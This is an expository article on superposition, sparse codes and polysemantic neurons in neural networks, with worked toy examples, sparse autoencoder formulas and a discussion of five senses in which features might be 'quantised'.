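# Sparse superposition and quantised features in neural networks

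## Features, sparse codes and what "quantised" means

Superposition is a way for an artificial neural network to represent more properties of its inputs than it has neurons. Each property has its own direction in a shared space, and the directions overlap. This works because the properties are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input, so they seldom interfere with each other. A further claim is that the properties are quantised, meaning that they come in discrete units rather than blending into one another. However, "quantised" covers at least five separate claims, and a network can satisfy one while plainly failing another.

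### The additive model

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function. The ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with $m$ neurons produces a list of $m$ numbers, the activation vector $h$, for each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is in French".

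A feature is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside cat and car. The second, a property that humans can understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They loosely adopted the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

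Take a layer with two neurons and three features: the text is in French, it mentions a dog, it is a contract. Each feature has a feature direction, the vector that it adds to the activation vector when it is present. Let the three directions be $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, i.e. three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120° to each other. The feature value is the number that multiplies the direction on a given input; it is zero when the feature is absent. A French text with a feature value of 0.8, without dogs and without contractual language, then gives $h = 0.8 \cdot (1, 0) = (0.8, 0)$. In general

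$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i w_i, \qquad n > m,$$

where $f$ lists the $n$ feature values and the columns $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions.

To read a feature back, a later layer can take the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction (multiply entry by entry, then add). For the French text this yields 0.8 for French, −0.4 for the dog and −0.4 for the contract. The two values of −0.4 are interference, a false signal that arises because the directions overlap. Both are negative, so a ReLU removes them, and all three feature values come back exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use the same three directions and point out where the scheme breaks down. If all three features are present with equal values, the arrows cancel, $h$ is $(0, 0)$, and no procedure of any kind can tell that input from an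 empty one. Two features at once already do damage. With French at 0.8 and the dog at 0.6, the readouts are 0.5 and 0.2. (The second neuron in this example responds to dogs and to contracts, which makes it a polysemantic neuron.)

The claim that trained networks really work like this is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi and colleagues write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

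where $\rho_j(x)$ measures property $j$ of the input $x$. Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear. Whether a text is in French is a very non-linear function of its letters, and the hypothesis allows for that. One argument in its favour comes from the way networks compute: every layer begins with a weighted sum, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, and would need several layers if it did not.

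*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Papers also differ in whether they word the hypothesis in terms of binary or graded features, which matters for quantisation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) works from an explicit definition for binary attributes, and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes the usual hypothesis in terms of the presence or absence of features. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, an input has a higher or lower score along each of thousands of directions. The formula allows both readings because it does not restrict $\rho_j$ to zero and one.

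Sparsity has a more exact definition. A feature is sparse if the probability that it is non-zero,

$$p = P(f_i \neq 0),$$

is small. (Elhage and colleagues state the complement, $S = 1 - p$, so their sparsity of 0.99 means $p = 0.01$.) Suppose that the three features above occur independently of each other. With $p = 0.5$, two or more of them coincide on half of all inputs, and the readouts are often wrong. With $p = 0.01$, they coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, which is roughly one in a hundred of the inputs on which any feature is present at all. It should be noted that this is a statement about $f$. The activation vector itself need not contain any zeros: for the French text with a dog it is $(0.5, 0.52)$.

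The value of $p$ also does not determine how strong a feature is when it occurs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes each feature with two random variables, $u_i$ for whether it is active and $v_i$ for how strongly. If $v_i$ is constant, the feature has only two values, on and off. If $v_i$ varies and the variation carries information, the feature has graded values. Both kinds of feature can be equally sparse, because sparsity depends only on $u_i$.

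### From images to language models

Sparse coding is older than the study of superposition and comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented, edge-like patterns. They treated an image $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, which play the part of feature directions, and looked for the functions and weights that minimise

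$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity that spreads over many weights $a_i$. Several forms of $S$, including $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$, gave similar results. After training on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes, the great majority of the 192 functions were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of the cells. The objective did not specify edges; fidelity and sparseness were enough to produce them. The weights were sparse but not binary. Their distribution had a peak at zero and long tails, and the size of a weight mattered to the reconstruction.

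Their sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covers the case closest to superposition, where the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The basis functions then overlap, and a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a given image. This selection makes each unit's response deviate from a purely linear one.

Word embeddings brought the idea to language. A word embedding assigns each word one vector, computed from the company that the word keeps in a large body of text, and it was unclear what such a vector contains when the word has several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the senses sit on top of each other:

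$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots,$$

with one term for the article of clothing, one for the drawn match and so on. Under their model of how text arises, the weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences. They checked this with artificial words. They replaced every occurrence of two unrelated words by a single new token, computed its vector afresh and compared it with the predicted sum. With GloVe, a standard method for computing word vectors, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for a thousand such pairs and 0.77 for thirty thousand.

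Since a word's senses are not known in advance, Arora and colleagues recovered them by sparse coding, with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions they call atoms of discourse. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) represents each word with five atoms and reports that the result captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker does.

Word vectors are looked up in a table rather than computed by a network, but Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition also arises in small networks during training if the features are sparse enough. When the features were dense, the same networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension.

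### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a toy network researchers know the features, having made them. In a language model they have to estimate them, and the usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of a larger one. The version in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), *Towards Monosemanticity*, has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of estimated feature values,

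$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and the decoder adds up directions in proportion to these values,

$$\hat h = b_d + \sum_i \hat f_i\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ form the dictionary, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are biases. The dictionary usually has many more entries than $h$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model.

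Reconstruction alone would be easy with so many directions to choose from, and the result would mean little. The training loss therefore contains a second term:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\hat f_i|.$$

Every non-zero entry now adds to the loss, and $\lambda$ controls how much. The directions must keep a fixed length, since the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its values and lengthening its directions. The penalty is also known to reduce the values of features that are rightly active.

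Another method drops the penalty, keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, an encoder output of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). This fixes the number of active entries per input directly and does not penalise their size. Neither method pushes the surviving entries towards a common value, so neither guarantees on/off values.

Finding the best sparse code exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a trained network is certainly not doing it between one layer and the next. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder, about as powerful as the layers under study, because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot access. They took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they found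 it suggestive that similar features appear in different models.

### The three-step framework

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) joins these lines of work into a single argument. The first step, identifiability theory, is meant to explain why activation vectors should be sums of features. The theory assumes that hidden variables $z$ (there is an elephant, there is a pink ball) produce an image through an unknown non-linear process, and that a network turns the image into an activation vector. A 2024 theorem states that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, if the network learns to classify and reaches the best possible value of the standard classification loss, the whole path from $z$ to the activation vector is linear. The paper illustrates this with an image network whose activation vector for an elephant together with a pink ball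 is close to the sum of its vectors for each alone.

The second step is sparse coding. Suppose the path is linear, at most $K$ of the $N$ hidden variables are active at once, and the activation vector has $M$ dimensions. Compressed sensing theory then guarantees recovery of the hidden variables with high probability once $M$ exceeds a constant multiple of $K \log(N/K)$. Sparse autoencoders approximate this step, though Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the autoencoders' one-pass encoder falls short of optimal recovery.

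The third step is to check the features against human judgement, because nobody knows the true features of a real network. In a word intrusion task, people see the words that a unit responds to most strongly, mixed with one that doesn't belong (one, two, three, elephant), and try to pick out the odd one. In a 2012 study cited by Klindt and colleagues, precision on a test like this rose from 46% to 92% when sparse non-negative codes for word vectors replaced a standard dense compression.

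The weak point is the connection between the first two steps. The theorem assumes that there are as many dimensions as hidden variables, and that the variables are dense and lie on a sphere. But superposition means there are fewer dimensions than variables, and sparse coding needs the variables to be sparse. Klindt and colleagues list both gaps as open questions. They add that plain addition loses information about which properties belong together, since "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whichever shape is blue. The journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps the three steps, and its abstract presents the first as established. It seems fairer to call the framework a research programme with two well-understood parts and an unproved connection between them.

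### Five meanings of "quantised"

Nothing in the three steps requires discreteness. Klindt and colleagues illustrate $z$ with zeros and ones but develop the theory for real numbers, and they mention discrete variables as a further assumption that one might make. What such an assumption would amount to depends on what is supposed to be discrete: the inventory of features, their values, their sharing of dimensions, the response of later layers, or the course of learning. (The everyday meaning of "quantisation" in machine learning, storing a network's weights at low numerical precision, is a different matter.)

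A quantised inventory means that the features form a countable list, with nothing between entries. The objects in a scene are an example: entry 42 stands for the elephant, another for the ball. The elephant's pose is a counterexample, because the elephant can turn by any angle and its orientations form a closed loop without natural units. Modell and colleagues develop this case and describe features as manifolds, which are continuous curves or surfaces in the space of activation vectors where neighbouring points represent similar meanings. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but that sparse coding can still pick up their local structure.

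A method can also produce a discrete list when what it describes is continuous. In the theory of Arora and colleagues, the topic of a text moves through a continuum of vectors, and they advise thinking of a discourse as a small region rather than a point. Their procedure still returns a definite number of atoms because they fix that number beforehand. The size of any sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also fixed in advance.

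A feature is quantised if it is either absent or present at one of a few fixed strengths, often just one. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example with two features that are each 0 or 1 and share one dimension in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The result is 1, −1 or 0, and the only ambiguity is that 0 can mean both features are present or neither is. The word senses of Arora and colleagues are not quantised. If "tie" meant the article of clothing in three quarters of its occurrences and the drawn match in the rest, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and changing the mix of texts would shift them continuously.

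Sharing is quantised if features divide up the available dimensions in fixed fractions. Elhage and colleagues express a feature's share as a ratio. Let $e_i$ be the direction $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The share is then

$$D_i = \|w_i\|^2 \Big/ \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k \cdot e_i)^2.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features overlap with its direction. For the three arrows at 120°, each dot product between different arrows is −0.5, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, meaning that three features share two dimensions equally. When all features were equally important and equally sparse, the shares in the toy networks clustered at such fractions, including 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 2/5. In the same study's counterexample, five equal features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, but as one of them becomes rarer, its neighbours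 gradually move closer to it and the shares drift away from 2/5. The pentagon collapses into two opposed pairs only when that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Elhage and colleagues expect features in real networks to be unequal, so the drifting case is the one relevant to those networks.

A response is quantised if the output of later layers stays flat while the activation vector moves within some range, called an activation plateau, and then jumps. A language model's most probable next word behaves this way, because small shifts leave the same word on top until another overtakes it. The underlying probabilities change with every shift. A ReLU with a negative bias is an intermediate case. With a bias of −0.2, it returns zero for every readout up to 0.2, which is how the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues discard small amounts of interference. Above that threshold, the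 output increases linearly from zero, without a jump.

Learning, finally, is quantised if a network acquires its abilities in separate steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed this in order to reconcile two observations: average error falls smoothly as networks grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. They suppose that prediction breaks down into an enumerable set of skills ("quanta"), each of which a network has either learned or not. Let the $k$-th most used skill matter on a share of inputs proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and let a network learn the skills in that order. After the first $r$ skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

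$$\sum_{k>r} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{r^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

which is a smooth power law made up of many small steps.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 subtasks that appeared with very different frequencies. In each, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average error declined smoothly. The researchers also compared language models of different sizes from the Pythia series, with up to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the error fell sharply at one size, but for most it fell at several.

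Tokens whose loss falls gradually have been called polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and it has been suggested that each draws on many skills. That may well be right, but it means that a gradual curve can neither refute nor support the quantisation hypothesis, because it can always be read as a sum of steps too small to see. Sharp transitions in suitably chosen groups of examples are better evidence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that sorted a language model's errors into groups and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

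Some of the five claims can be true of a network while others are false. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have a definite list of features by construction, share dimensions in fixed fractions when the features are alike, and show sudden jumps during training. Yet their feature values are graded, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Conversely, on/off features can be given random directions, so that their shares of the dimensions take no particular fraction. If the next layer then reads those features linearly, its response has no plateaus either. A network might also learn all at once to estimate the angle at which an object stands, even though its output is a continuous quantity.

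## What polysemantic neurons show

Researchers proposed superposition to explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the one-layer language model they studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. The observation is older than the word "polysemantic". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to 2016, and neuroscientists call the same thing in brain cells mixed selectivity.

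A neuron that responds to many unrelated things can appear to have one meaning if one looks only at its strongest responses. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe a neuron in an early layer of a small Pythia model that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Yet when they ran 10 billion tokens of text through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

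### The attempt to label GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, automatically in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). GPT-4 processed passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". Given only that explanation, it then predicted, token by token, how strongly the neuron would fire. Each explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

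Most explanations of neurons scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Over 1,000 explanations reached 0.8. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7% of the total, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations.

The other 98% are not necessarily polysemantic. As OpenAI pointed out at the time, a neuron might also represent a single concept for which people have no word. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did, and more capable models scored higher, so a current model would probably find adequate descriptions for more neurons than GPT-4 did in 2023. Multiple meanings do seem to account for some of the low scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activity into components, explains each one separately and obtains higher correlations than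 single descriptions do in three open models, although a longer description would fit somewhat better in any case.

A high score does not guarantee a single meaning either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that fitted the explanation, and the explanation covered only half of the inputs on which they fired. The "days of the week" neuron fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages per neuron, five of them with its strongest responses. If a neuron fires on "2000" but never on "2001", the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" can still score perfectly, since "2001" is unlikely to appear in ten passages.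 Huang and colleagues also swapped the neurons' values between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied.

Words with several meanings can also distort such counts. A neuron that fires for river banks and for savings banks could be responding only to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this problem and notes that earlier studies of polysemanticity did not check whether the inputs shared a word form. Shared spelling cannot explain a neuron that fires for both Korean text and HTTP requests, but it can inflate the count of polysemantic neurons. Some measures also define polysemanticity loosely. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text, and reports an overlap of more than 60% between the two classes of one dataset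 in GPT-2. A neuron that is active on nearly all English text would meet this definition without representing two features.

### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

There is little doubt that polysemantic neurons exist, even if nobody has a reliable count. The argument from there to superposition has three premises:

1. Many neurons in a layer respond to several unrelated features.
2. The additive model holds, i.e. the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions.
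3. If the layer had enough neurons for all its features, training would give each feature a neuron of its own.

The layer therefore represents more features than it has neurons. This argument depends most on the third premise. The reverse inference, from superposition to polysemanticity, does not need that premise. If there are more features than neurons and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature.

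A small example breaks the third premise. Take two neurons and two features, French text and dogs, with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each neuron has one meaning. Now rotate both directions by 45°:

$$w_{\text{French}} = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_{\text{dog}} = (-0.71,\ 0.71).$$

French text raises both neurons, while a dog lowers the first and raises the second. Both neurons are now polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so they do not overlap and there is no interference. With French at 0.8 and the dog at 0.6, the activation vector is $(0.14, 0.99)$, and the dot products with the two directions return exactly 0.8 and 0.6. (With three directions at 120°, the same two values came back as 0.5 and 0.2.)

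This holds for any number of features. A rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, hence

$$(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R\, W = W^\top W.$$

The matrix on the right contains all the dot products between feature directions, which stay the same under any rotation, while the responses of individual neurons change. Shi and colleagues, who use the 45° example, therefore define superposition using only directions. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy. The rotated pair does not meet this definition because its directions do not overlap.

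Whether real networks contain such rotations depends on the kind of layer. Individual coordinates have no special status in word embeddings or in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Elhage and colleagues explain that one can multiply all word embeddings by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and obtain a model that behaves identically. Mixed coordinates are therefore normal in these layers and are not evidence for or against superposition.

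Neurons that apply a ReLU are different, because the function acts on each coordinate separately. If the rotated pair passes through a ReLU, a text with both features at 1 gives $(0, 1.41)$, and so does a text with only the dog at 2. The unrotated arrangement keeps these two texts distinct, which is one reason training might produce it. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and it is the best support for the third premise. They stress that it encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

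Sparsity weakens the encouragement. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the confusion can arise on only one input in 10,000, and the essay argues that noise in training may well outweigh such a small benefit. It adds that some computations call for mixed neurons. One way for a network to multiply two numbers is to use

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big],$$

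with neurons that approximate the two squares. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find neurons that respond to both, though the problem has exactly two dimensions and nothing is in superposition.

### Collisions by chance

Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, studies a toy network with $n$ features and $m \geq n$ neurons. The network receives one feature at a time and has to reproduce it, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations. The benefit of reproducing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all weights down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

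Two given features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability $1/m$. Since there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, about $n^2/2m$ of them collide. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, and interference drives at least one feature off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite. One feature then makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, a ReLU at the output tells them apart, and nothing in training separates them. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore roughly

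$$\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this comes to 2.5, even though at least 900 neurons are unused. The experiments followed the predicted trend. Adding neurons is a poor remedy because the collisions disappear only once $m$ approaches $n^2$, which is 10,000 here.

Lecomte confirmed that the features in the model line up completely with the neurons, so the polysemanticity does not come from a rotation of the features. The two colliding features overlap, since they point in opposite directions along one axis, even though plenty of other dimensions are free. A strict reading of Shi and colleagues' definition would count the pair as superposed. But the model does not have more features than dimensions, and the overlap does not support the claim that the network ran out of dimensions.

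No one knows how often this happens in large networks. The toy network never receives two features at once, and one commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features coincided often enough. The reply was that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. This is plausible, but the report does not test it. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in ordinary training. The published version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, gives noise in the neurons as a second possible cause.

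Bricken and colleagues found polysemanticity without superposition in real language models. Hoping to get cleanly interpretable neurons, they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally frequent features, A to D, that never occur together and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the next token in a quarter of cases and has to guess between three tokens in the rest, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The example has fewer neurons than features, but no superposition, because no later layer can tell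 A from B.

Polysemantic neurons are therefore expected under superposition, but also under several other conditions. The essay says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of them, and acknowledges that it has not demonstrated the alternatives in real models. That position seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about likelihood, and better evidence would have to come from studying more than single neurons.

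### Reading a feature from several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such evidence in small groups of neurons. They trained probes, each limited to at most $k$ neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from a layer's activations. With $k = 1$, the method finds the neuron that best tracks a property, and with larger $k$ it tests whether a few neurons together do better. They probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

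Their clearest case is the phrase "social security". A language model receives it as two tokens and has to recognise that the pair means something that neither word means alone. For each of 21 such compounds, the researchers found many neurons that fired on the compound but not when either word was paired with a different word. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the summed activations of three of the "social security" neurons separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

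The sum of several neurons can identify a phrase that none of them can identify alone. Suppose three neurons each return 2 for "social security" and up to 4 for certain other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of the three. No threshold on a single neuron isolates "social security". But the sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 4 for anything else, so a threshold of 5 on the sum isolates it.

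This result alone doesn't exclude a rotation. In the rotated pair, too, neither neuron identifies French by itself, but their sum does. The case for superposition is that there are far more common phrases than neurons, and each of these neurons responds to a great many phrases. Phrases also suit superposition unusually well, because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token. Still, Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compounds and inferred the rest.

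They also found evidence in the weights. In an idealised model of phrase detection in superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which cancel partial matches such as "social" without "security". The researchers found this pattern mainly in the early layers. They estimate that the first quarter of a model's fully connected layers (the layers that contain the neurons) uses substantially more superposition than the rest, but this estimate depends on how accurate the idealised model is.

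If a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the feature may be composed of simpler ones rather than stored in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. Three neurons with one meaning each (living, female, plays soccer) would identify her together but not individually, and the same is true of superposed neurons. This explanation is less convincing for "social security", because the neurons involved have no single meanings to combine.

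The same study found neurons that appear to have only one meaning, mostly in the middle layers. One fires on French text, and another fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When the researchers fixed a single French neuron at zero, the prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the largest model. They think it is infeasible to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a rare second trigger could occur somewhere in billions of tokens. Their French neuron already has exceptions, such as French names in English text. Even so, the contrast between early and middle layers suggests that the degree of superposition varies within one network.

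### Which sense of "quantised" is at stake

Polysemanticity is loosely related to just one of the five meanings, the sharing of dimensions. In the rotated pair, every neuron responds to two features, yet each feature's share $D_i$ is 1 because the features' directions are orthogonal. In a chance collision, every neuron involved also responds to two features, but each feature's share is 1/2. A list of what activates a neuron cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot show that shares settle at fixed fractions.

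Calling a neuron that responds to cats and cars "polysemantic" assumes that cats and cars are two separate features, which is what one would want to prove. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that where a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. Whether the small model's neuron has one meaning or three depends on the list of features one starts with.

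The remaining meanings need other kinds of evidence. A text either contains "social security" or it doesn't, but the neurons that detect the phrase activate to varying degrees. A successful yes/no classifier does not show whether later layers use these differences. Testing whether those layers respond in jumps requires experiments that change the activations, and testing whether learning proceeds in steps requires comparing models at different sizes or stages of training.

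## How sparse features come to share dimensions in a small network

Researchers can most easily see whether features share dimensions, and in what proportions, in a small artificial network, because they choose its features and can read the learned feature directions off the weights. Most of the evidence that sharing is quantised comes from one such network, which Elhage and colleagues trained in many variations.

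### The model and its loss

The network has to pass $n$ feature values through a layer with fewer dimensions, $m$, and reproduce them on the other side:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

The same matrix writes the features into the layer and reads them out again. For feature $i$, the number that enters the ReLU is

$$\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i,$$

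i.e. the feature's own signal, the interference from other active features, and a bias. Each feature value is zero with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, independently of the other features. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ matters.

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. The loss of the linear version is, up to constants,

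$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as more directions reach length 1, an effect Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second grows with every overlap. For two equally important features in one dimension, with weights $a$ and $c$, the loss is $2 - 2(a^2 + c^2) + (a^2 + c^2)^2$, which reaches its minimum of 1 when $a^2 + c^2 = 1$. A network that ignores the second feature ($a = 1$, $c = 0$) also reaches 1, so sharing the dimension between the two features doesn't lower the loss any further.

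With the ReLU, the answer depends on how many features are active at once. The loss splits into

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2} L_2 + \dots,$$

where $L_k$ collects the errors on inputs with exactly $k$ active features. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases. For an active feature with the value 1, $L_1$ is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

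The ReLU removes negative interference, as it did for the three arrows at 120°, so this interference adds nothing to the loss. If two directions are less than 90° apart, a negative bias can still cancel the interference, but it also lowers the readout when the feature is present. From $L_2$ onwards, interference also affects the readouts of active features, where the ReLU cannot remove it without losing signal.

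Overlap does less harm when features are rare. Representing a feature helps the network whenever that feature is present, which happens with probability $p$. Overlap causes errors when a second feature with an overlapping direction is present too, which happens with probability $p^2$. Halving $p$ therefore halves the benefit but cuts the expected error from overlap to a quarter.

A network trained on five features of unequal importance, with two dimensions to store them in, gave the two most important features a dimension each when the features were dense. When each feature was active with probability $p = 0.2$, the network stored four features as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions) and did not represent the fifth. At $p = 0.1$ it stored all five in a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features entered superposition first as the data became sparser,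 and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is $W = [1, -1]$, the pair from the discussion of on/off features, with $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Shi and colleagues work out how well this does if each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The decoder is exact if at most one feature is present. If both are, $h$ is 0 and it misses both. The mean squared error of each feature is therefore $p^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the share of the variance that the decoder explains is

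$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks.

A linear decoder does not benefit from sparsity. The variance of $h$ is twice that of $f_1$, and the covariance of the two equals the variance of $f_1$, so their squared correlation is 1/2 for every $p$. Half of the variance of $f_1$ therefore stays unexplained however rare the features are. This is because any straight line that gives a high value for the first feature at $h = 1$ must give a low one at $h = -1$, where the correct value is the same as at $h = 0$.

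The features in this calculation are on or off, but the result does not depend on that. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original model, the decoder still makes errors only when both features are present. Each readout is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6. This gives $R^2 = 1 - 2p/(4 - 3p)$, which is higher than in the on/off case.

| Probability $p$ that a feature is present | ReLU decoder, on/off values | ReLU decoder, graded values | Best linear decoder |
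|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 50% |

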